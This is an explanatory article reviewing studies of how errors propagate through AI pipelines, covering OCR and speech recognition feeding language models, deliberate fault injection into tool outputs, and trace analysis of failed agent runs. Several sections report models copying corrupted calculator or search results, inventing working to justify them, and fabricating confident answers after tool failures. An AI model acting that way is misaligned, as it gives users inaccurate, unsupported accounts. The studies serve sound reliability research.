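Scoring the search step as well as the answer helps to show which step the OCR errors affect. On very wide pages, both scores fell by the same amount, which suggests that OCR errors made the search miss passages. Where formatting carried meaning, the search usually still found the passage, but the text no longer contained the information GPT-5 needed.

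One contract in the study, for example, set a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the earlier figures of 90 days and $5,000 struck through. The OCR system copied every character but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model could not determine which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract. The oracle transcript helped only because the annotators had recorded formatting. A transcript with every character correct but no strikethrough would have had the same fault as the OCR output, so substituting it would have shown no gain.

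Across all document types, answers based on PaddleOCR-VL's text were 73.54% accurate. Sun and colleagues report two accuracy figures for answers based on the correct text, 100% in one place and an average of 89.76% in another. The lower figure matches the average gap of 16.22 points they also report, and would mean that 61% of the failures came from OCR (16.22 of 26.46 points). If the 100% figure is right, all of them did. Either way, the share would probably be smaller for a typical office archive, because the researchers deliberately picked the kinds of document that cause trouble.

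### Speech recognition and language models

In speech, researchers can vary the amount of upstream error by adding noise. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) converted 1,500 written Korean questions to synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the audio with the speech recognizer Whisper. Four language models then answered each question from a passage they always received as correct text. In the oracle condition, the models received the original written question instead of the transcript.

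The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. Whisper got 3% of characters wrong with clean speech, 11% when the noise was as loud as the voice, and 50% when the noise was 10 decibels louder.

| Model | Original text | Clean speech | Equal noise | Noise 10 dB louder | Inherited share at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 56.9 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 29% |
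| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.9 | 72.3 | 67.8 | 45.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.4 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 50.5 | 50% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 78.2 | 77.5 | 72.3 | 51.5 | 55% |

With clean speech, recognition errors accounted for only 2% to 3% of each model's failures. In the loudest noise, they accounted for about half of the failures in three models but only 29% in SOLAR, which received the same transcripts. SOLAR answered many more questions wrong even with correct transcripts, so there were fewer right answers that a bad transcript could turn wrong. The share of failures inherited from the recognizer therefore depends on the language model as well as the recognizer.

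Jung and Choi argue that stronger models can do little about information lost in transcription. In one of their examples, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became one about "the first dynasty". Warning in the prompt that the question might contain recognition errors hardly changed the two largest models' results and made SOLAR's worse.

Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly on 53.4% of the 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, compared with 72.9% on the whole test with the original text. The paper doesn't give the model's score on the original versions of those questions, so some of the gap could be because they were harder.

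A model that takes audio directly doesn't need a transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which is built on a language model similar to Qwen2.5 7B, scored 9.9 points higher than the combination of Whisper and Qwen2.5 7B in the loudest noise. With clean speech it scored 3.8 points higher, but a perfect transcript would have raised the combination's score by only 0.6. Most of the 3.8-point lead must therefore come from some difference between the models other than transcription errors, and part of the 9.9-point lead may too.

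In another task, transcripts from a strong recognizer did better than direct audio. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) tested systems that find an object in an aerial or satellite image from a spoken description. The text-based system scored 81.00 with correct text, 80.80 with transcripts from the strong recognizer, and 53.00 with transcripts from a weak one. The best system that used the audio directly scored 72.00. The weak recognizer tended to get position words such as "upper-left" wrong, which are needed to tell similar objects apart. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, recognition errors accounted for 60% of the failures with the weak recognizer and 1% with the strong one.

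All these speech results come from controlled tests. Jung and Choi used a single synthetic voice, so error rates in everyday use could be quite different.

### A large effect can be a small share

An upstream error can do serious harm when it occurs but still explain few of a pipeline's failures. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from the pipeline used to build its benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers. Language models sorted human reviewers' comments into categories, then judged which of the comments disputed by an author were wrong. People checked the results for 50 papers.

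Weighted by the number of words, the later judgments were wrong 31.41% of the time when the sorting was correct and 47.45% of the time when it was imperfect. But only 15.73% of the wrongly judged words came from comments with imperfect sorting, because the sorting was correct for 89.01% of the text.

Let f be the share of text with imperfect upstream output, e₁ the error rate there and e₀ the error rate elsewhere. The share of errors found in the imperfect part is

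f × e₁ / (f × e₁ + (1 − f) × e₀)

The imperfect part contributes 0.1099 × 47.45% = 5.2 points of error and the rest contributes 0.8901 × 31.41% = 28.0 points, so the imperfect part accounts for 15.7% of the total error.

Even this overstates what better sorting could achieve, because some of those comments would have been misjudged anyway. If perfect sorting lowered their error rate to 31.41%, the overall rate would fall from 33.2% to 31.4%, removing about 5% of the errors. If half the text had imperfect sorting and the two error rates stayed the same, perfect sorting would remove 20% of the errors.

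Deng and colleagues compared comments as they found them, without correcting the sorting and rerunning the judgments. They warn that difficult papers may cause errors at both stages. Errors did cluster by paper, with no wrong judgments in 48% of papers and only wrong judgments in 18%. The true effect of imperfect sorting could therefore be smaller than 16 points. An oracle substitution would settle this by comparing the same comments with and without the sorting error.

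The benchmark had a second path, which also grouped similar comments and then judged disagreements between reviewers. On that path, only 3.17% of the wrongly judged words came from entries with an upstream problem. The error rate in those entries, calculated from the published figures, was about 2%, compared with 24.63% in the clean ones. But only two entries had an upstream problem, so this path provides almost no evidence about whether errors spread.

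### Scoring a stage by itself

Another way to separate the stages is to score one of them against its own correct answers. Welscher and colleagues did this for place names, because a geocoder can hide or amplify a language model's mistakes. If a model puts a town in the wrong district, a geocoder that ignores the district may still return the right coordinates, giving a distance error of zero. A stricter geocoder might return another town with the same name, hundreds of kilometres away.

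Nine models had to name the country, the state or province, and the district for each of 4,381 place names. The best model, Phi4-14B, had an F1 score of 0.99 for countries and 0.87 for districts.

F1 makes the second result look better than it is. Under the study's rules, a wrong name counts only against precision and a blank only against recall. If every answer is right, wrong or blank, and a share a of them is right, then

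F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

so an F1 of 0.87 means that about 77% of the district names were right. For countries, the figure is about 98%.

A stage's own score measures how often it fails, but the stage with the lowest score may not be the one most worth fixing, as the camera views showed. Welscher and colleagues suggest that a geocoder might do better with only the country or state, which models usually get right, than with a district that is often wrong. They didn't run a geocoder, but a researcher could test their suggestion by running the same one with the models' districts, with correct districts and with no districts.

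### When correct output is the wrong standard

The answer key can itself be a proxy. Welscher and colleagues took each place's coordinates from a gazetteer and looked up which district contained that point. This works for a village, but they also kept rivers, which can cross many districts. A model that names the right district for the stretch of river in the article can lose credit because the gazetteer's point is in another district.

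Replacing an upstream stage with a proxy oracle can understate how many failures that stage causes. Masis and O'Connor's oracle geoparser, for example, gave correct place centres, but the models needed boundaries. A small gain after substitution may mean that the stage caused few failures, or that the "correct" output lacked what the task required. A second substitution with richer output, such as bounding boxes instead of centres or text that keeps its strikethrough, can show which explanation is right.

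Perfect input may also never be available, so the gap between a pipeline's score and the ceiling set by an oracle can include errors that no existing program avoids. With the spoken descriptions of images, replacing the weak recognizer with the strong one gained 27.8 of the 28 points that perfect text would have gained. With difficult documents, even PaddleOCR-VL left the score 16 points below the ceiling. A developer choosing a program can learn more by substituting the output of a real alternative. On historical books in InduOCRBench, answers were 8.63% accurate with GPT-4o's transcription and 83.45% accurate with HunyuanOCR's.

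## Corrupting tool outputs on purpose

Fault injection is the reverse of oracle substitution. A researcher runs the tool normally, changes only the part of its output that bears on the answer, and checks whether the change reaches the final answer.

Suppose a geocoder returns a longitude of 2.35 for Paris. A researcher changes it to 7.35, leaves the latitude, place name and "OK" status unchanged, and asks the model for the longitude of Paris. If the model answers 7.35, the number almost certainly came from the altered output. The shuffled paragraphs that Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave their agents contained no value that could be traced this way.

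### The broken calculator

In 2024, Sun and colleagues used this method to test how far models trust a calculator. They generated 300 equations with three whole numbers and two operators, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and included a calculator result for each in the prompt. Five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, had to refer to that result when answering. If the right answer was 25, the altered result might be 21 (one digit replaced), 205 (a digit added, which changes the magnitude) or −25 (the sign flipped).

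When the calculator's outputs were corrupted, accuracy fell to as much as 47 points below the model's best score without a calculator. Models often copied the wrong number and invented working to justify it. Every type of corruption caused a sharp drop, except flipped signs for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

The models could detect more errors than they corrected. Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 altered results with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly. Even if it accepted every correct result, it must have rejected at least 58% of the altered ones. When it had to supply the answer, it gave the right one for only 23% of the equations with altered results.

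Whether models rejected a wrong result depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. By that pattern, models would struggle to notice a longitude of 7.35 instead of 2.35, because only one character differs, although the point moves about 370 km. Most models noticed a wrong last digit more easily than a wrong digit elsewhere, and all of them rejected far fewer errors when the right answer was above a million. They also spotted errors more easily in equations they could solve, but the larger models rejected most wrong results even for equations they had failed to solve.

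### Altered searches, summaries and calculations

The calculator experiment placed the result in the prompt, so the models never called a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that made their own calls to three tools.

For web search, the researchers used 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a question set that labels each item by how quickly its answer changes. The agents wrote their own queries and received up to five results each time. Another language model had rewritten the results to support a wrong answer they had chosen in advance. For a question about the German chancellor, the wrong answer was Olaf Scholz (a former chancellor), "11" (the answer to a different question) or Teslan Fengrave (an invented name). When the correct answer was a number or date, the invented one was absurd, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

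The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that the main agent asked to summarize a document. The main agent received a five-sentence summary of each of 45 papers and novels, but not the full text. In one condition, the summary had a false main claim in place of the true one. For example, it described the Transformer, a neural network design that relies on attention, as relying on convolution. In another, the summary included a false claim alongside the true ones.

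The code executor ran the model's Python on 300 single-operation arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. For plausible errors, the factor was between 1.01 and 2, and about half of these errors were 10% or smaller. For implausible errors, it was between 2 and 101. They also flipped the sign in half of the problems.

They calculated two rates. The adoption rate is how often the injected content appears in the final answer, among runs in which the model received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool, which here meant in at least two of three attempts. The averages over the 14 models, in percent, were:

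| Tool | What the researchers injected | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Search | Answer to a different question | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of the main claim | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | Extra false claim | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code executor | Error of up to a factor of 2 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
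| Code executor | Error of a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

The models accepted invented answers about three times as often as answers to a different question. They may have checked whether an answer was the right type more than whether it was true. For a question about a chancellor, the invented "Teslan Fengrave" looks like a possible name, while "11", the answer to a different question, does not.

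A program scored the arithmetic by matching numbers. For the other tools, a language model judged whether the answer had adopted the false content, and it agreed with the human majority on 98.5% of 200 search answers. It missed three of the 31 adoptions in that sample and had no false positives, so the true adoption rates for search may be slightly higher. The sub-agent figures are less certain. Human annotators reached no majority on 29 of 155 summaries, and the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 14.9% to 40.7%.

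The adoption rates for different tools also have different ceilings, because a summary can leave a claim out. In six of the models, correct returns led to a correct answer 94.2% of the time for search, 68.1% for the sub-agent and 99.8% for the code executor. These models adopted plausible errors 75.4% of the time for search, 39.0% for the sub-agent and 40.2% for the executor. The adoption rate for errors was therefore about 80% of the rate for correct content with search, 57% with the sub-agent and 40% with the executor.

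The executor's 35.5% adoption rate depends heavily on flipping half of the signs. Models adopted 56.3% of plausible errors with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Without sign flips, the rate would have been about 56% for the same models. Among errors with the right sign, models adopted 20.5% of wrong sums but 64.4% of wrong products, which are harder to check without a tool.

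The prompt in the executor test told the models to use the tool, which could raise the adoption rate by encouraging copying. But the denominator included every scheduled run, so a run in which the model skipped the tool counted as a non-adoption and lowered the rate.

### Larger models and reasoning

No model resisted plausible errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of those from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search. The lowest adoption rate for search errors was 41.1%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

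Larger models usually adopted fewer errors, and so did models that reasoned at length before answering. The table shows adoption rates for plausible errors, in percent:

| Change | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B → 235B | 81.9 → 75.7 | 42.2 → 38.6 | 52.2 → 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B → 31B | 78.9 → 66.0 | 61.4 → 22.5 | 21.0 → 20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano → mini | 83.4 → 72.0 | 40.5 → 23.9 | 60.4 → 48.8 |
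| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 81.4 → 77.2 | 54.9 → 28.6 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning off → on | 81.9 → 63.1 | 42.2 → 32.5 | 52.2 → 39.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off → on | 75.7 → 57.7 | 38.6 → 35.5 | 37.9 → 19.2 |

Reasoning also cut Qwen3 30B's override rate in search from 75.2% to 38.5%, but with the sub-agent, the rate rose slightly for both Qwen models. The rates with and without reasoning are not fully comparable, because reasoning also changes which items a model can answer alone. On the arithmetic problems, reasoning raised Qwen3 30B's accuracy without the tool from 65.6% to 87.6%, so its override rate with reasoning covers many problems that the rate without it left out.

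Yang and colleagues also ran the search test with plausible errors on four stronger models, using 90 of the questions and one run per condition:

| Model | Questions on which it received the wrong answer | Adoptions | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 39 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 32 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 32 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
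| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 44 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are below the 14-model averages of 68.0% and 56.4%, although Gemini 3.7 Flash did better on the full set. The models rank differently by adoption rate than by the total number of wrong answers adopted. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate, but it received the wrong answer on only 54 questions, so it and Claude Opus 4.8 adopted the fewest wrong answers overall. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate but adopted the most wrong answers. With so few questions, we can conclude little from the differences in override rate. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

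### What the override rate adds

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that a model relies too much on its tools, because tools are meant to supply information the model lacks. In the sub-agent test, models adopted 55.4% of the false claims about papers published after their training data ended, compared with 24.0% for older, well-known papers. An agent has little basis for rejecting a summary of a paper that wasn't in its training data and that it can't open.

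The override rate deals with this by counting only items that the model answered correctly without the tool. All 14 models could say without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey, instead. In search, adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for those that change quickly, while the override rate stayed between 53.6% and 56.1%. Much of the difference in adoption therefore seems to come from what the models knew beforehand.

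A model can answer correctly without the tool by guessing. Yang and colleagues ran another test with 60 four-choice questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about long documents. The agent received a report on the document with one decisive sentence altered, and the average override rate was 91.9%. But a model that guessed at random would get at least two of three attempts right on about nine of the 60 questions. The seven models averaged 40.3% without the report, so some of the correct answers they lost after receiving it were probably lucky guesses.

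Even when the model does know the answer, deferring to the tool can be sensible. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions and search on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that search is right is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%

Fault injection tests only cases in which the tool is wrong, so a model that always copied the search result would have an override rate of 100%, even though it would be following a good policy. The override rate measures how much harm a fault does when it occurs. Whether the model defers too much also depends on how often faults occur and how easily the model could have checked the result.

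The fault in the executor test was easy to detect. It multiplied every number in the output by the same factor, so a program that also printed the number 1 would have exposed it.

### Longer tasks and two faulty tools

Yang and colleagues found that the effect persisted in more complex tasks, but at very different rates. Three models searching for answers to MuSiQue questions, which require two to four linked facts, had an average override rate of 47.3%. On GSM-Hard, a set of math word problems with large numbers, seven models averaged 21.4%. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 75.1% of the plausible errors with the right sign in single-operation problems but only 17.5% in GSM-Hard, so a rate measured on one kind of arithmetic may not apply to another.

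In another test, six models had to combine two tools. In each of the 54 tasks, they used search or a sub-agent to find a literary fact, matched the fact to a number in a table, and used the code executor to apply an arithmetic operation to that number. The researchers corrupted the outputs of both tools but kept the sign of the calculated result correct.

| Tools | Accuracy with correct returns | Accuracy with both corrupted | Adoption of the wrong fact | Adoption of the wrong calculation |
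|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent and code executor | 98.8% | 26.2% | 49.1% | 55.0% |
| Search and code executor | 98.4% | 19.8% | 62.6% | 52.7% |

These results are close to what would happen if the models adopted each error independently of the other. They would then avoid both errors in 0.509 × 0.450 = 23% of the sub-agent tasks and 0.374 × 0.473 = 18% of the search tasks. The match is approximate because the adoption rates cover only runs in which the corrupted value reached the model, while accuracy covers all runs. For example, GPT-OSS 20B received both corrupted returns in only 10 or 11 of its 54 runs with each pair of tools.

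### Whether the model saw contrary evidence

An agent that adopts a false value may have ignored evidence against it or never looked for any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *SSCBench*, using 1,191 runs with injected faults. Their agents handled customer requests in τ-bench, a simulated airline and online shop. For each fault, the researchers defined valid contrary evidence as evidence that came from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty tool output, concerned the same item and request, was unaffected by the injection, and was enough to contradict the false value given what the agent already knew.

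In one of the faults, the airline's system ignored a change to a reservation but reported success. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

- In 17 of those runs, the agent had seen the unchanged reservation before it relied on the report.
- In 27, it saw the unchanged reservation only afterwards.
- In 57, it never saw it.

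So in only 17 of the 101 adoptions did an agent rely on the report despite contrary evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs without ever seeing the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the report in only one. The two models differed mainly in whether they checked, which the adoption rate alone would not show.

When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that had led agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs in which agents re-read it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and adoptions rose from 76 to all 115. The adoption rate in such a test therefore depends on the tools as well as the model.

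Two other faults give stronger evidence of overreliance, because the same tool output contained both the false value and the evidence against it. In one, the researchers moved a return flight to a date before the unchanged outbound flight, and agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. In the other, they changed a payment's category but not its identifier, and agents adopted the false category in 89 of 150 runs. The agents may still have overlooked the contradiction, since the study records when evidence became visible, not whether the model noticed it.

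The search experiment by Yang and colleagues gave agents much less to check against. The edits removed the correct answer from the search results, and repeating a query returned the same altered text. In most runs, the only evidence against the false answer was the model's own memory. The results show what agents do when a tool consistently contradicts what they know, but they are less informative about what agents do when pages contradict one another.

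He and colleagues count any reliance on the false value during a run as adoption, while Yang and colleagues look at the final answer. In 26 of the 27 airline runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. Scoring only the final answer would probably count those runs as successes, even though the agent had already acted on the report.

### Changes too small to matter and answers no one could recover

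A fault-injection test can also fail because the injected change makes no difference to the task. When Truong and colleagues asked models to name the place at given coordinates, they also shifted the coordinates by random amounts, typically between 10 metres and 1 kilometre. The shifts were in the question itself and not in a tool return, but the logic is the same. Average accuracy was:

| Typical shift | Country | Province | City |
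|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 46.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 m | 79.1% | 51.8% | 5.8% |
| 50 m | 80.1% | 52.1% | 9.3% |
| 100 m | 82.3% | 45.8% | 7.1% |
| 500 m | 82.1% | 49.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 km | 81.0% | 48.3% | 7.0% |

Truong and colleagues interpret the flat results as a sign that models understand coordinates rather than just memorizing them. The city results can't show this, because the models were already wrong more than 92% of the time and their accuracy could barely fall further. Country-level accuracy could have fallen a lot, but moving a point by a kilometre almost never puts it in another country, so the right answer stayed the same. By the threshold from *Tools Fail*, the error was too small to matter to the task.

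The changes between rows are also mostly sampling noise. A 10-metre shift cannot plausibly raise province accuracy by 5.5 points. The six levels had about 567 samples each, which adds up to the task's 3,400 samples, so each level probably used different places. A better test would shift the same points far enough to change some of the right answers, then check whether the models' answers changed too.

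The opposite problem arises when an injection removes so much that nobody could answer. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, disturbed single tool calls in four ways and measured how often seven models still completed the task. The average success rate was 97.9% with no disturbance and:

- 91.8% with changed tool names or descriptions
- 77.3% with vague or contradictory requests
- 68.8% with faults while the tool was running, such as timeouts
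- 45.5% with altered tool outputs

Altered outputs hurt every model's performance the most, and the worst kind of alteration was missing evidence, with a success rate of 14.2%. Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 of the missing-evidence cases, who judged that the answer was still at least partly recoverable from what remained in all of the mild cases, 70% of the medium ones and 35% of the severe ones. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the task had become impossible. The best response is then to say that the evidence is missing, but a benchmark that accepts only the original answer counts this as a failure.

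Excluding these cases does not change the ranking. If the four kinds of altered output carry equal weight, the other three average about 56%, which is still the lowest of the four groups. But success rates do not show whether a run failed because the model used a wrong value or for some other reason.

### How closely injected errors resemble natural ones

Researchers inject errors into tool outputs so that they know exactly what is wrong and can repeat the test. Zheng and colleagues used small local programs with fixed outputs for this reason. They warn that the success rates may not apply to live services, which add problems such as access limits and lasting side effects.

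The executor test is probably the least natural of the three by Yang and colleagues. A working Python program does not multiply its output by 1.1. When code gives a wrong number, the fault is usually in the code, which the model wrote and can inspect. In the experiment, the output could be wrong even when the code was correct, so a model that carefully reviewed its program would have become more confident in the false number.

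The plausible search errors are closer to real ones, because web pages often contain outdated names and figures. But real search results tend to include both outdated and current pages, while the experiment made every relevant result give the same false answer.

Sun and colleagues also studied errors that occurred naturally in a program that controls a simulated household robot. The program includes the object detector that mistook a tomato for an apple. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject 214 outputs of the detector and 490 actions proposed by the robot's planner. With no warning and no step-by-step reasoning, their F1 scores were between 43 and 68 out of 100. On the calculator results, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were each 92% accurate under the same kind of prompt. This gap is a reason not to assume that success on injected errors will carry over to natural ones. It does not show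 that natural errors are harder to detect in general, because the two scores measure different things and the robot task also required the models to interpret images.

In the robot task, the model should accept outputs with harmless mistakes, but every altered calculator result was an error it should reject. A model that rejected anything unusual would do well on the altered results but could cause needless delays in a real pipeline.

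Natural errors are also rarer than injected ones, so to estimate the harm in use, a developer has to multiply the adoption rate by the frequency of the fault. If 2% of searches returned only a plausible wrong answer and the model adopted 68% of those answers, about 1.4% of its final answers would be wrong for this reason. Developers can measure the adoption rate by injecting faults, but they need records of the tool in use to find out how often the fault occurs.

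### Injecting a correct value for the wrong quantity

Most injections replace a true value with a false one, so they don't test proxy values. The Olaf Scholz example comes close to testing one. A page saying Scholz was chancellor from 2021 to 2025 is true, and a model that used it to name the current chancellor would be using a correct value for the wrong date. But Yang and colleagues had the search results rewritten to present Scholz as the answer, which turned the proxy value into a false statement.

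The method of He and colleagues leaves proxy values out by definition, since it requires an authoritative record that contradicts the injected value.

A test for proxy values would keep the tool's output true and change only which quantity it describes. A researcher could ask for Brazil's western limit and have the geocoder return either the correct limit of −73.983, the centre's longitude of −53.189 labelled as the centre, or the same −53.189 with no label. An answer of −53.189 would be easy to recognize in all three conditions. If the model gave that answer despite the label, it had enough information to avoid the mistake. If it did so only when the label was missing, the fix would be to change the tool's output format. The test would also need a no-tool control.

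Masis and O'Connor's experiment resembles the version with no label. Their prompt's sentence about the Arabian Sea, for example, gave its longitude and latitude without calling them a centre. They didn't compare this wording with a labelled version, so their results can't show whether Llama 70B would have drawn a smaller Gulf of Oman if the prompt had labelled the coordinates.

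## Reading execution records to find where a failure began

A researcher who injects a fault knows where the error started, but when a pipeline fails on its own, an investigator has to find the starting point in the trace, which is the log of the run. A full trace contains the prompts, the model's messages, every tool call with its arguments, every tool return, intermediate values and the final answer. If a geocoder returned Paris, Texas, for example, the investigator can check the trace to see whether the model's query was "Paris" or "Paris, France".

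### Inherited and new errors

An error often becomes visible long after it begins. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs for *LongRCA Bench*, averaging 156 steps each, and had computer science students find the step where each failure began. In the median run, 48 more steps followed that one.

The students looked for the earliest step that introduced an error which contributed to the failure and which no later step repaired. Steps that only passed the error on or revealed it did not count. If one agent gave another a faulty instruction, the failure began with the instruction unless the second agent departed from it or added an error of its own.

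In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly lodging prices as the totals for a two-night stay. The failure began at step 73, when the agent first made this mistake. In later steps, it checked the budget repeatedly and corrected the food and activity costs, but not the lodging total. The recorded price was a proxy value because it was correct for one night but not for the whole stay.

### A test for inherited errors

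Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, built 68 data-analysis tasks from public notebooks. Each task is a session of about 33 requests, many of which depend on earlier results. The researchers call a wrong answer a cascade error if it meets three conditions:

- The current step is sound, with no obvious new error.
- It used a wrong result from an earlier step.
- Correcting that result would probably make the answer correct, or close to correct.

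In an invented example, a shop has 1,000 orders worth £50,000, including 200 cancelled orders worth £10,000. The shop received 600 of the orders (£26,000) online, and 150 of those (£6,000) were cancelled. The user asks the agent to leave out cancelled orders throughout.

| Request | Correct answer | Agent's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Total revenue | £40,000 | £50,000 | The agent kept the cancelled orders |
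| 2. Online share of revenue | 50% | 52% | The method was right, but the table from request 1 was wrong |
| 3. Average online order | £44.44 | £26 | The agent divided online revenue by the number of all orders |

The second answer is a cascade error, because the same calculation on the correct table gives 50%. The third answer also used the wrong table, but correcting the table would only change the answer from £26 to £25, so the main cause is the new mistake in the division.

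If the agent had also saved a correct table and opened the wrong one for request 2, Xu and colleagues would call this a state management error. They use a third label, context memory error, when an agent forgets a rule from earlier in the session.

An error caused by a proxy value does not meet the second condition, because the earlier result was correct. Masis and O'Connor found one such error by reading Llama 70B's written working. The model had used the centre of Iran as the northern edge of the Gulf of Oman, and the failure began with that choice.

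Xu and colleagues tested five models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45% accuracy. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then labelled 3,207 wrong answers from a sample of the tasks. Cascade, state management and context memory errors together made up between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of each model's failures. Cascade errors were the most common of the three, so they must account for at least one failure in six. That is a share of wrong answers rather than of separate mistakes, and the two can differ because a single early mistake can spoil many later answers.

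People who labelled 200 of the wrong answers without seeing Codex's label agreed with it 81.5% of the time. On another 200, chosen to include borderline cases, they agreed 89% of the time, but they had seen the label and its supporting evidence first, which may have influenced them.

### Failed tools and confident answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents do after a tool fails. The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, introduced nine kinds of fault, and compared each final answer with the correct one.

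Of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6% ended in a correct answer and 37.1% in an honest failure, usually a report that the data was unavailable. The other 17.3% ended in a fabrication, defined as a confident answer with wrong or unsupported values. The fabrication rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, about 19% for both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The kind of fault also made a large difference. These are the results for six of the nine, in percent of runs:

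| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

"Fabricated" is a slightly misleading word for some of these answers. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows, and the agent added up what it received.

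The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger of partial data. In about 100 of the 324 partial-data runs, the fault never occurred or left the output unchanged. If none of those runs ended in a fabrication, the rate among the rest was about 56%.

Different faults affected different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a test that kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. What the tool returns therefore affects how often agents fabricate an answer, although for Llama 3.1 8B the rates with partial data and with the message were close (37% and 33%).

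The researchers conclude that agents typically accept faulty data the first time they see it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. This evidence is indirect, because an agent that noticed the problem could have gone straight to another source, and only 27.8% of the 554 runs ended in a fabrication. A test that removed the agents' written reasoning also supports the idea that agents often fail to question the data. Fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures.

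A failure is easier to repair when it produces an error message, because the message identifies the call that failed and often the reason. The agent can retry a call that timed out or look for another copy of a locked file, and a program can stop the run or alert a person. If a tool calculates a total from half the rows and reports no error, the agent, the program and the person have no reason to act.

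Loud failures don't always lead to more correct answers. When permissions were denied, 6.6% of answers were correct, but the agents in that test could not change the file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change them, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 4.2%, so the agent also has to be capable of making the repair.

### Valid format and degraded evidence

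Pipelines often check that a model's output has the right format before passing it on. Suppose one stage summarizes a complaint about a £35 bank fee and leaves out that the bank has already refunded it. The next stage can still fill in every required field, recording the fee as 35 and the refund as due. A format check accepts this record because the fee field contains a number and the refund field contains a yes-or-no answer. The check doesn't compare the record with the original complaint.

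*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) measured format and evidence separately. The study used 60 cases based on complaints to a US financial regulator. Each case had four versions, which were clean, compressed with some loss of detail, missing parts, or contained conflicting information. For each version, the model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited it, and then tried to resolve any problem in an escalation stage. These three stages produced 240 groups of linked outputs, one for each version of each case.

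| Evidence | Valid format (decision, audit, escalation) | Stage success (same order) | Audits that detected a problem | Escalations that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51%, 52%, 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% | – | – |
| Compressed | 85%, 80%, 72% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 48 of 48 | 0 of 43 |
| Parts missing | 58%, 68%, 53% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 41 of 41 | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting | 79%, 88%, 63% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 52 of 52 | 0 of 37 |

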